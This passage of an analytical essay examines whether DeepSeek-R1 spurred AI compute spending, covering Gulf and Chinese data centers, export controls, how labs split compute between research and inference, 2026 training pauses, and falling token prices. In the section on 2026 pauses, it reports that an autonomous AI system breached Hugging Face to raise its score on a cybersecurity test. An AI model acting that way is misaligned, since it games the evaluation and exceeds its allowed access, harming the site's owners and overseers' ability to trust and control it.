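| Saudi Arabia | Amazon's $5.3 billion cloud region | More than 6 GW by the state-backed company Humain | Some AMD chips, capacity unknown |
| European Union | – | "Gigafactories" for €20 billion, later about €30 billion | – |
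| China | A national program of data centers | Alibaba's plan for about $52 billion, and funds of $11 billion and $8 billion | Many sites, including Huawei's 170 MW Horinger |

### An Emirati campus for American companies

On 15 May 2025, almost four months after R1's release, President Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates attended the unveiling of a 5 GW data center campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an AI company controlled by the Emirati president's brother, is building it with American partners. The first part, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW site. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, puts the site's cost at $30 billion. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates $37.9 billion, including chips.

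The official purpose of the campus has little to do with catching up, although four months is long enough for a government to react to a new model. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), its computing is reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, which are supposed to serve people within 3,200 kilometers, nearly half of the world's population. Being close to users shortens the wait for an answer but does little for training, so the campus seems to be meant mainly for inference.

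OpenAI will be the main user of Stargate UAE, and Epoch AI thinks G42 will probably own the chips. OpenAI might still train models there, in which case Emirati money would fund more computing for a lab already at the frontier. That could speed up the race without adding a competitor.

The public statement that comes closest to suggesting a racing motive is from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The National (2025) reported that he called Sheikh Tahnoun, the president's brother, "a true believer in AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Altman was thanking a business partner, so the remark is weak evidence of what the sheikh wants. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, instead presented AI services as a possible Emirati export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

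Workers began clearing land for Stargate UAE in June 2025. In late November 2026, Epoch AI still listed no computing power in operation there. It projected that the first two buildings, with 200 MW, would open in December and that the site would reach 1 GW in January 2028. These dates are uncertain because Epoch AI's latest satellite image was a year old.

The war between the United States and Iran, which began in February 2026, has affected the rest of the campus. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two of Amazon's data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target. The Straits Times reports that the UAE will probably finish the first phase in Abu Dhabi but spread the remaining data centers across the country. Officials are also considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings.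 G42 said work was going to plan.

Protection of this kind would make each megawatt more expensive, so Emirati spending on AI could rise without any increase in computing. If the war delays the later sites, the delay also won't be evidence of how the UAE reacted to open models.

### Saudi Arabia's plans and its chips

Saudi Arabia was attracting data centers before DeepSeek-R1. Amazon announced its Saudi cloud region in March 2024 and should open it in December 2026, according to ServerNews. Humain, backed by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, later announced much larger projects.

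| Announced | Partner | Size | Expected use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Nvidia | Up to 500 MW over five years, starting with 18,000 chips | Cloud computing and AI development |
| 2025 | AMD | 500 MW over five years | Rental for training or inference |
| October 2025 | Qualcomm | 200 MW, starting in 2026 | Inference |
| November 2025 | Nvidia | Up to 600,000 chips over three years, some of them in the US | Partners include xAI and Amazon |
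| November 2025 | Amazon | Up to 150,000 chips | Customers worldwide |
| October 2026 | Nvidia | Up to 84 MW, about 27,000 chips | 50 MW for an unnamed US customer |

Most of these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the projects. NVIDIA published the first plan, and HUMAIN (2025) published the plan for 600,000 chips. The plan for 150,000 chips comes from Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025). Covington (2025), a law firm that advised Qualcomm, describes the inference project, and Fortune (2025) values the AMD deal at $10 billion. The plans overlap, so adding them up would count some chips twice.

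Humain has installed far less than this. MEA Tech Watch's *Humain Secures 211 Land Plots in Saudi Arabia for Gigawatt-Scale AI Expansion* (2026) reported in March that two 100 MW sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, would open by the end of June. In September, Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported that AMD chips were serving customers and that up to 250 MW more would follow from 2027, but did not give the capacity of the chips already running. In October, MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported that Humain was still looking for a contractor to build a 100 MW site in Riyadh for about $1 billion.

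Humain's latest Nvidia order is also small compared with the earlier announcements. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports 27,000 chips, 4.5% of the 600,000 planned a year earlier. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that about 60% of the new capacity is for the American customer. That customer could be training a frontier model or running a chatbot for office workers.

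Humain is preparing its electricity supply for much more computing. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) describes two loan agreements that Humain signed with a Saudi state fund on 8 November 2026. One provides up to $293 million for chips that use about 25 MW. The other provides up to $373 million for substations, power lines and grid connections that could eventually supply 1 GW.

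At the same amount of lending per megawatt, filling that gigawatt with chips would take $11.7 billion, over 30 times the loan for the grid. The power lines are a fairly cheap way to keep the option of installing chips later, and it makes sense to start with them because grid connections often take the longest to arrange. The loan doesn't commit Humain to buying the chips. Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September that the company was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors and still planned more than 6 GW in Saudi Arabia.

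### Why the Gulf states are investing

Oil is a strong rival explanation for the spending. Both countries want industries that will bring in money when oil and gas no longer do, and they have land and energy to offer data center builders. The link to oil is especially direct in Saudi Arabia, where the state oil company, Aramco, owns 49% of Humain. A government with oil revenue to invest would have had reason to build data centers even if DeepSeek had not released R1.

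Gulf investment also depends partly on American demand. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026), from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area. US companies also face long waits for power and equipment, so some are looking abroad. Part of their demand may come from racing among American labs. The Gulf's spending would then result from a race between other parties, much as Microsoft's does when it fills an order from OpenAI.

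The United States also decides when the Gulf can buy chips. In return for access to American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the export of tens of thousands of Nvidia chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. If an Emirati company had wanted chips since early 2024 but could not buy them until that approval, its purchase would come after R1's release even though R1 did not cause it.

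Fear of dependence explains these deals less well. The UAE accepted American conditions on who may use its computing, and Humain has spread its orders over four American suppliers, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Groq. That protects Humain if one supplier is late or expensive, but not if the US government withholds permission for the sales.

### Local use and frontier training

Open models helped Humain develop its own AI. The company said in November 2025 that it would use Nvidia's open Nemotron technology to train Humain Chat, an assistant for the world's 400 million Arabic speakers. Fortune reports that Aramco has spoken openly about using DeepSeek's models. Both cases fit the idea that open models bring in newcomers, but neither is an attempt to build the strongest model, and an Arabic assistant can succeed while well behind the frontier.

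Governments and companies may reasonably prefer such systems. Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, give an AI system four scores between 0 and 1, for capability, trust, affordability and compliance with local requirements such as language and where data is stored. Its value to an institution is

*F* = *w*₁ × capability + *w*₂ × trust + *w*₃ × affordability + *w*₄ × local compliance,

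where the weights add up to 1 and differ between institutions. In their example, a regulated European financial company gives trust a weight of 0.35 and local compliance 0.30, which leaves 0.35 for the other two.

If a local model matches an American one on trust and price and scores 0.5 higher on compliance, the compliance lead adds 0.15 to its value. Even if capability had all the remaining weight, the American model would need a capability score more than 0.43 higher to have the higher value. A buyer like this has little reason to pay for a race to the frontier. Baciak and colleagues go further and call separate national AI systems a mathematical necessity, but this follows from the weights they assume, and they leave measuring the weights institutions actually use to later work.

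Researchers disagree about how governments should respond to DeepSeek's success. Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues (2026), in *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*, suggest that it may have made national control over AI look achievable, and so encouraged countries to build data centers and models. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government holding a model's weights already has that control, so it can build data centers without building its own models. Both could be right about computing for local users, which R1 made more useful, but they differ on whether governments should also want to train rival models.

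Europe's plans leave open whether it is racing to build competing models. The EU's 2025 plan put €20 billion into AI gigafactories, which are large computing centers. By November 2026 the plan had grown to seven centers for about €30 billion, the news agency Xinhua reported from a meeting of EU leaders. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, presented the centers as part of a wider push for technological sovereignty. That stated motive would fit a center that runs downloaded models for hospitals as well as one that trains a competitor to Claude. The amount is also modest for a race, at less than half of what Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2026.

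Bakhtiarifard and colleagues count the European plan and the Chinese investments as part of a global arms race, but they also write that countries are adding computing "even if the near-term purpose of scaling up is unclear". If the purpose is unclear, it is hard to conclude that governments bought the computing to reach stronger AI before a rival.

### China's plans after R1

China has its own frontier developers, so it is a better place to look for the effect that the catch-up argument predicts. But its government was adding computing capacity long before R1. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes the Eastern Data, Western Computing program, which began in 2022. In 2023, China had 14 national supercomputing centers and 633 large data centers. The government aimed for a total capacity of 300 exaflops, or 300 quintillion calculations per second, in 2025.

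Alibaba followed in early 2025 with a plan to spend about $52 billion over three years. The Industrial and Commercial Bank of China set up an $11 billion fund for technological innovation, and a national fund for the AI industry received $8 billion. Funds this large take time to arrange, so officials may have begun work on both before anyone outside DeepSeek had seen R1.

Of the three, Alibaba is the most likely to have reacted to DeepSeek. It develops open models, and DeepSeek, a much smaller Chinese company, had just become world famous for one. But Alibaba also rents out computing, so it would have had reason to announce the same plan whether it wanted to overtake DeepSeek or host DeepSeek's models.

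The timing of Chinese labs' launches may be a better sign of rivalry. Baciak and colleagues describe a wave of new models around the Lunar New Year of 2026 and trace this timing to DeepSeek's success a year earlier. A shared holiday deadline pressures labs to finish on time, but launching around the holiday is also good marketing and need not speed up development.

The sums are small by American standards. Alibaba's plan comes to about $17 billion a year, half of what Meta spent in the third quarter of 2026. The plan and the two funds total $71 billion, about a tenth of what the four large US companies plan to spend in 2026.

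### How chip limits distort Chinese spending

Chinese companies can't buy all the chips they want, so a small budget doesn't necessarily mean they lack ambition. US export rules keep Nvidia's best chips out of the country, and the main domestic supplier, Huawei, makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. The article argues for keeping the export rules.

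Epoch AI traces much of the shortage to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip quickly enough to keep it busy. Nvidia can get 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese memory makers expand. Over the same two years, Nvidia's advantage in the computing it obtains from each gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. The gap in total computing is the product of the two:

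2026: 73 × 3 ≈ 220

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Huawei would produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. Beijing could spend more on memory factories, but it can't buy more chips than manufacturers have produced.

The chips available to Chinese companies also provide less computing per dollar. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia that cost an estimated $6.4 billion and provides as much computing as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE will cost $7.6 billion for 253,000 H100-equivalents, or $30,000 each. A dollar spent at Horinger bought less than 40% as much computing. The comparison somewhat favors Stargate UAE, because its chips will be newer and computing gets cheaper every year.

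Huawei's Horinger data center has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026). Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep training on Western chips whenever they can get them.

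Chip limits therefore push Chinese capital spending in two directions. Scarcity reduces how much companies can spend, while poorer chips raise the cost of reaching a given amount of computing. Neither effect depends on whether the best open model is free.

The chip shortage may be one reason R1 existed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued in the week of the sell-off that DeepSeek's engineers found efficient training methods because they could not simply add chips. If that is right, the export rules both held down Chinese spending and encouraged an efficient open model. Someone who saw only China's cheap models and small budgets might wrongly conclude that the models had made large budgets unnecessary.

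Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries, as Brookings pointed out, and the cost of those chips then appears in capital spending outside China. The United States moved to restrict this on 19 November 2026, when it began requiring a license for advanced chips for data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A lab that loses its rented chips may have to replace them with domestic ones that cost more for the same work. Chinese capital spending could then rise in 2027 while the computing available to Chinese labs falls.

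## How much computing goes to building stronger models

A company's accounts record what it paid for AI chips but not how it uses them. The same chip can help train the next frontier model, run a research experiment or answer a customer's question. Only the first two bring stronger AI closer, so the pace of a race depends on how labs divide their computing as well as how much they have. The best available figures suggest that OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic in the first half of 2026, used more of their computing for research than for serving customers.

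### Experiments, final training runs and inference

Researchers at a lab run many experiments, most of them smaller than the final training run, to find out which designs, data and training methods work. The final run then produces the model that the lab releases, and inference serves that model to customers. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* points out that dividing computing into just training and inference, as people often do, hides the experiments. At OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, final runs took only a small part of the research budget.

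Epoch AI explains that a frontier lab has many plausible ideas and has to pay to find out which ones work. A follower can read about the successes and skip some of the failures. DeepSeek's detailed reports would therefore have saved other developers money even if they never used its weights. The cost of a single training run, such as DeepSeek's $5.6 million run, is also a poor guide to the cost of staying at the frontier.

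Shares of spending only approximate shares of computing. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a carefully planned final training run does, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer calculations.

Labs can move chips between training and inference because both rely on much the same arithmetic. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic spent years building software that assigns its work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which owns xAI, now rents part of its data center capacity to its rivals Anthropic and Google. Part of SpaceX's construction spending therefore supports other labs' models.

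This flexibility has limits. A large pretraining run needs many thousands of closely connected chips, while a company can serve customers from scattered sites. Some chips, like those Humain ordered from Qualcomm, are meant only for inference.

Computing labeled "inference" can also include research. In reinforcement learning, a model writes millions of practice answers, and a lab's own engineers use AI agents to write code and run experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that outsiders track how labs allocate computing and how much of their research is done by AI. The second measure matters more as agents take over research, because much of the work on the next model would then happen on chips counted as running finished models.

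### OpenAI's computing budget

Epoch AI cites press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. The reports also include $1 billion for research computing, a cost OpenAI spread over several years. Elsewhere, Epoch AI estimates the whole research and development budget, including training, at about $5 billion. The table combines this estimate with Epoch AI's later ones.

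| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computing | about $7 billion | about $17 billion | about $50 billion |
| Inference share | about 26% | about 40% | – |
| Research and training | about $5 billion | about $9 billion | – |

Epoch AI projected the $9 billion during 2025 and used the 40% figure for inference to estimate whether AI companies can become profitable. The $17 billion follows from its statement that OpenAI's commitment for 2026 was roughly triple its 2025 budget. These estimates don't fit together exactly, because $9 billion is 53% of $17 billion, while spending 40% on inference would leave 60%.

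The share of OpenAI's computing used for research and training fell from nearly three quarters to somewhere between 50% and 60%, but spending on them rose by about 80%.

A simple example shows why a falling share need not mean slower research. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing and uses 50 for research. A year later it has 200 units, and the research share has dropped to 30%:

200 × 30% = 60 units.

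Research computing has grown by a fifth. It would have shrunk only if research's share of total computing had fallen below 25%. With a $50 billion budget in 2026, OpenAI would spend less on research than the $9 billion projected for 2025 only if research's share fell below 18%.

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. On that assumption, the lab in the example would advance about 10% faster. In the same model, growth in computing also reduces the effect of restraint. Halving research's share of computing from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to 22.1, because a lab that moves more slowly has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

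A lab that keeps its computing budget flat but raises the share used for research from 30% to 50% gets 67% more research computing. This could speed up a race considerably without any increase in capital spending.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's prospectus gave outsiders a better view than press reports did, because it contains the lab's own accounts. Its computing and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of this went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers, as Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

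If "most" means more than half, Anthropic spent at least $4.4 billion on research computing in those six months, nearly twice what it had spent on all its computing a year earlier. Research spending therefore grew quickly even if all its computing in 2025 had gone to research.

The next table compares costs with sales in each quarter. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus Forlini's second-quarter figures. The third-quarter cost comes from Dina (2026), who reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that computing took 58% of revenue.

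| 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Computing ($ billion) | Computing as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 4.7 | 3.3 | 71% |
| April–June | 11.6 | 5.6 | 48% |
| July–September | 16.8 | 9.7 | 58% |

Anthropic's computing costs rose 74% between the second and third quarters, while its revenue rose 45%. In the first half, serving customers cost at most 18 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, it would have cost about $3.1 billion in the third quarter, leaving $6.7 billion for other computing. That is more than Anthropic spent on other computing in the previous six months. This estimate is rough because Anthropic may have paid for new capacity before it could use it, or customers may have used more computing per dollar as prices fell.

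There is also reason to be careful with the official split, because a company about to sell shares looks better if its existing product earns a high margin, and assigning shared computing costs to research raises that margin. Downing's account fits this concern, since it describes Claude as covering its serving costs.

Even so, the split is much better evidence about racing than the budgets of Microsoft or Amazon. If Anthropic had bought computing mainly to meet demand, most of it would have served customers, but the company used most of it to develop future models. It might have done so even without close rivals, because better models also attract customers. The accounts therefore show that Anthropic invested in stronger AI more clearly than they show its reasons for doing so.

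Other labs' chips are harder to track. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI computing, and Epoch AI doubts that their frontier labs use even half of it. The companies use the rest to recommend videos, place advertisements or serve cloud customers. If a company's frontier lab uses 40% of the company's chips and devotes 60% of those to research, only 24% of the company's AI computing goes to building stronger models. The company could greatly increase its capital spending and leave that research almost unchanged, or double the research without spending more by taking chips from its advertising business.

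### The growth of training runs

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a useful baseline for scale because Meta said how many chips it used. Training it took 30.8 million chip-hours, equivalent to about 80 days on 16,000 Nvidia H100s. The table shows how long later clusters would need to supply the same number of chip-hours.

| Collection of chips | Size in H100s or equivalents | Time to match Llama 3.1 405B |
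|---|---|---|
| Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1, 2024 | 16,000 | 80 days |
| Meta's cluster for Llama 4 | over 100,000 | under 13 days |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2, 2026 | about 1.16 million | 27 hours |
| All of OpenAI's data centers, about the end of 2025 | about 1.7 million | 18 hours |

The size of Colossus 2 is calculated from the earlier comparison with Huawei's Horinger site. Epoch AI converted the electric power of OpenAI's data centers into the OpenAI figure. The times are lower limits because OpenAI's chips are in different places, and no lab could train one model on all of them as efficiently as Meta trained Llama.

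An 80-day training run on all of Colossus 2 would use about 72 times as many chip-hours as Llama 3.1 405B did. This is an upper limit for the site over that period and doesn't show that anyone has done such a run, especially now that SpaceX rents out some of the site's capacity. The leading closed labs seldom publish the size of their runs, so the size of the largest runs of 2026 is unknown.

Even as capacity grows, a new model may take a smaller training run than the one before it. OpenAI used less computing for the final run of GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for that of GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more for GPT-5's development as a whole, including experiments. Measuring the race by the size of OpenAI's flagship runs would therefore suggest that it slowed in 2025, even though research spending nearly doubled that year.

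Epoch AI's explanation further weakens that conclusion. OpenAI had not yet worked out how to use much more computing productively in the later stages of training, and Epoch AI believes that strong market pressure led the company not to take the time to find out. If so, competition made the run smaller. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6. That model has since come out, but outsiders can't easily check whether its training run was larger.

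### The shift to reinforcement learning

For years, labs improved their models mainly by making pretraining larger. With reasoning models, they can also use more computing to extend reinforcement learning or to let the finished model write out more reasoning before each answer.

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 and its forerunner did not require a new data center at first. It took only about 5% as many chip-hours as training V3, their base model. A stage that small can grow twentyfold before it uses as many chip-hours as the original training.

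This shift began before R1. OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, four months earlier. The company already had a working example of the method, so it would have had good reason to extend it without DeepSeek.

R1's contribution was probably to spread the method. OpenAI had kept the details of o1 private, while DeepSeek published R1's weights, training procedure and results. Developers who knew only that o1 worked would otherwise have had to search for a training method themselves. This fits the argument that open models help latecomers catch up, but it gives less support to the idea that R1 changed what the leaders were doing. The market pressure behind GPT-5 may have come partly from DeepSeek, but it also came from Google and Anthropic, and Epoch AI's estimates don't separate their effects.

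Reasoning models also change what the split between research and inference means. If a model writes ten times as much before answering, the lab needs roughly ten times as much computing for the same number of questions. Some of the rise in OpenAI's inference share may come from longer reasoning rather than more customers. Because reinforcement learning consists largely of generating answers, a lab can also run much of it on machines it bought to serve customers, perhaps when fewer people are asking questions.

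### Pauses in training during 2026

A lab's decisions to stop or delay training show how much speed it will give up for caution more directly than its budget does. OpenAI and Anthropic both made such decisions in 2026.

An AI system acting autonomously breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI disclosed on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened safeguards. The two reports may describe the same pause.

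That disclosure also estimated that OpenAI's monitoring of AI systems uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. At that rate, monitoring $5 billion worth of inference would cost another $1 billion. A more careful lab may therefore need more chips, and part of an increase in spending could go to safety.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the announcement as a sequel to Amodei's September essay, which had called for a slowdown in AI development. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays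 next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and related projects.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial". By his account, the top American labs usually trail one another by no more than a few months, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds a year. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay would cut that lead by about half. Amodei has an interest in presenting the delay as a sacrifice, but the passage is good evidence that he sees himself in a race and tracks how far ahead he is of Chinese developers, most of which publish their models' weights.

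The announcement was also slightly surprising, because Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus five weeks earlier that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A short delay on one model is compatible with that policy if Anthropic expects to lose little by it.

If a company's computing is growing, starting a training run later delays the finished model by less than the wait, because the run has more chips to use. Josh You estimates in an Epoch AI data note, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, that this spending doubles every six months. If Anthropic's usable computing grows at the same rate, it has about 17% more after six weeks. Suppose a run would have taken 100 days on the chips available in November. If it starts six weeks later on the larger number of chips, it takes about 85 days and finishes about 27 days late instead of 42.

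The effect on the whole field should be even smaller, because the delay affected only one run at one company. Anthropic could also use the extra weeks to improve the run. Moving 100 specialists to alignment could matter more if they stay there, though chip counts would not show it.

### Whether Anthropic bought less computing

There is no sign that Anthropic reduced its purchases when it delayed the run, but the latest published figures come from a filing of 2 November, four weeks before the announcement. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in the filing Anthropic expected to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, with about $448 billion of the commitments falling before the end of 2030. That $448 billion works out at roughly $105 billion a year, more than two and a half times the company's third-quarter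 rate of spending on computing.

Published totals for these contracts vary so much that comparing them over time could easily mislead. Forlini gives $542–567 billion from the October prospectus. She separately mentions up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX and $125.2 billion in rent for data centers that partners will set up for Anthropic. Adding both brings the total to about $790–810 billion, close to the $800 billion that Mowshowitz reports. The difference between Forlini's total and the November figure therefore comes mostly from which contracts each includes, not from new purchases in the week between the two filings.

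Later filings may not show any effect of the delay either. At the third-quarter rate, six weeks of all Anthropic's computing costs about $4.5 billion, or half a percent of its commitments. The delayed run would have used only part of that computing, and Anthropic could use the freed chips to serve customers or run experiments. Like Meta, Anthropic would still have to pay for computing it had already ordered.

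## Whether cheaper AI led to more use and more spending

After DeepSeek released R1, AI became much cheaper, people used far more of it, and companies spent more on chips. Nadella had predicted this in January 2025, citing the Jevons paradox. But demand might have grown just as fast if prices had not fallen. The most careful study of how customers respond to price suggests that cheaper AI does not raise total spending on it in the short run.

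### How fast prices fell

Roodman and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. They calculated the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess at different dates over three years. In January 2025, a new OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop.

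The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition removes it. Ball similarly complained that labs have only a few months to earn back their costs. Open models are not the only cause of the price declines, since both models in the science example are closed models made by OpenAI.

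The rate of decline also depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI had earlier found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

Prices fell much less by other measures. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, calculated what customers paid on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can send requests to hundreds of models.

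| Measure | Source | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a given test score | Roodman and Bye | 13-fold fall |
| Posted prices, adjusted for the quality of the models | Zhu | 52% fall |
| Posted price of the same model over time | Zhu | 10% fall |
| Average price paid per token, 2025 | Demirer and colleagues | Roughly flat |
| Price per completed task | Zhu | Stopped falling |

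A customer who stays with one model sees its price fall by about a tenth a year. One who always switches to the cheapest model that matches last year's performance might pay a thirteenth as much. Customers on OpenRouter tended to move to better models instead. The median capability score of the models they used rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, while the average price they paid for input stayed close to $1 per million tokens.

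The price per task matters most for the Jevons argument, in which lower prices lead customers to buy more tasks. Zhu finds that reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price of a token fell. If customers were no longer paying less for each task, lower prices can't explain why they bought more. But customers may have received better work for the same money. Zhu's rates are also uncertain, because leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data changes the quality-adjusted rate by two thirds.

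### Growth on OpenRouter

Taboga uses OpenRouter data to estimate how many tokens customers used each week.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | All other models | Share of the four labs' closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

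Use of the four labs' closed models grew nearly fortyfold in 18 months, even though they lost most of their share. Their share fell by only two percentage points in the year after R1's release. Almost all of the loss came in 2026, when use of other models grew almost sixteenfold in six months. By July 2026, according to Axios, the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all open-weight and from Chinese companies: Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu.

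Estimates of open models' share of tokens in mid-2025 differ. Demirer and colleagues report that it rose from 25% in January to 45% in August and fell back to 25% by December, although they say in their introduction that it stayed below 30%. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, find an average of 21% from May to September.

Closed models kept that share despite much higher prices. Nagle and Yue report that open models cost 15.66% as much as closed ones on average from May to September, or about a sixth. They also report average summer prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, an eightfold difference. Taboga cites the sixfold difference but quotes the summer prices.

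Because closed models cost more per token, measuring by tokens exaggerates how much business the closed labs lost. In Nagle and Yue's data, open models had 21% of tokens but only 4% of revenue. If closed models still cost eight times as much per token as open ones in July 2026, the four labs' 23% of tokens would have brought in about 70% of customer spending.

Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter covers just under 1% of the market. Microsoft's Azure processed about 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, roughly as many as OpenRouter handled in that whole year. OpenRouter's data leaves out people who use ChatGPT and other chatbots directly, companies that buy from a lab or cloud provider under their own contracts, and anyone who runs an open model on their own machines. Its customers are disproportionately young companies and app developers, and programming accounts for nearly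 half of recent use.

Some of the growth also reflects OpenRouter's own popularity. Epoch AI's publications list, *Our latest work*, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while OpenRouter's traffic grew nearly eightfold in half that time. Smaller models produce more tokens per chip, which would explain part of the difference, but total AI use probably grew much more slowly than use on OpenRouter.

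### Spending on tokens and chips

Customers' bills rose too. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, cites an index from the data company Silicon Data. By June 2026 the price of a token had fallen more than 90% since 2023, and spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, called this the "Jevons paradox in action". The two changes cover different periods, so comparing them doesn't give even a rough estimate of how spending responds to price.

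According to the consulting firm Bain, the cost of a token halved between December 2024 and December 2025, while the number of tokens customers used grew by 450%, or 5.5-fold. Spending therefore grew about 2.75-fold.

Nvidia's revenue is a broader measure because it is the main supplier of AI chips. Taboga treats the near-doubling of Nvidia's quarterly revenue over the year to April 2026 as an example of the Jevons paradox. In November 2026, the news agency Xinhua reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier.

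These figures refute the January 2025 prediction that Nvidia would sell fewer chips. They measure customer demand less well, because labs also use the chips for research and higher prices can raise revenue. They also leave out competing chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips Broadcom shipped for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

### Why growth does not measure the response to price

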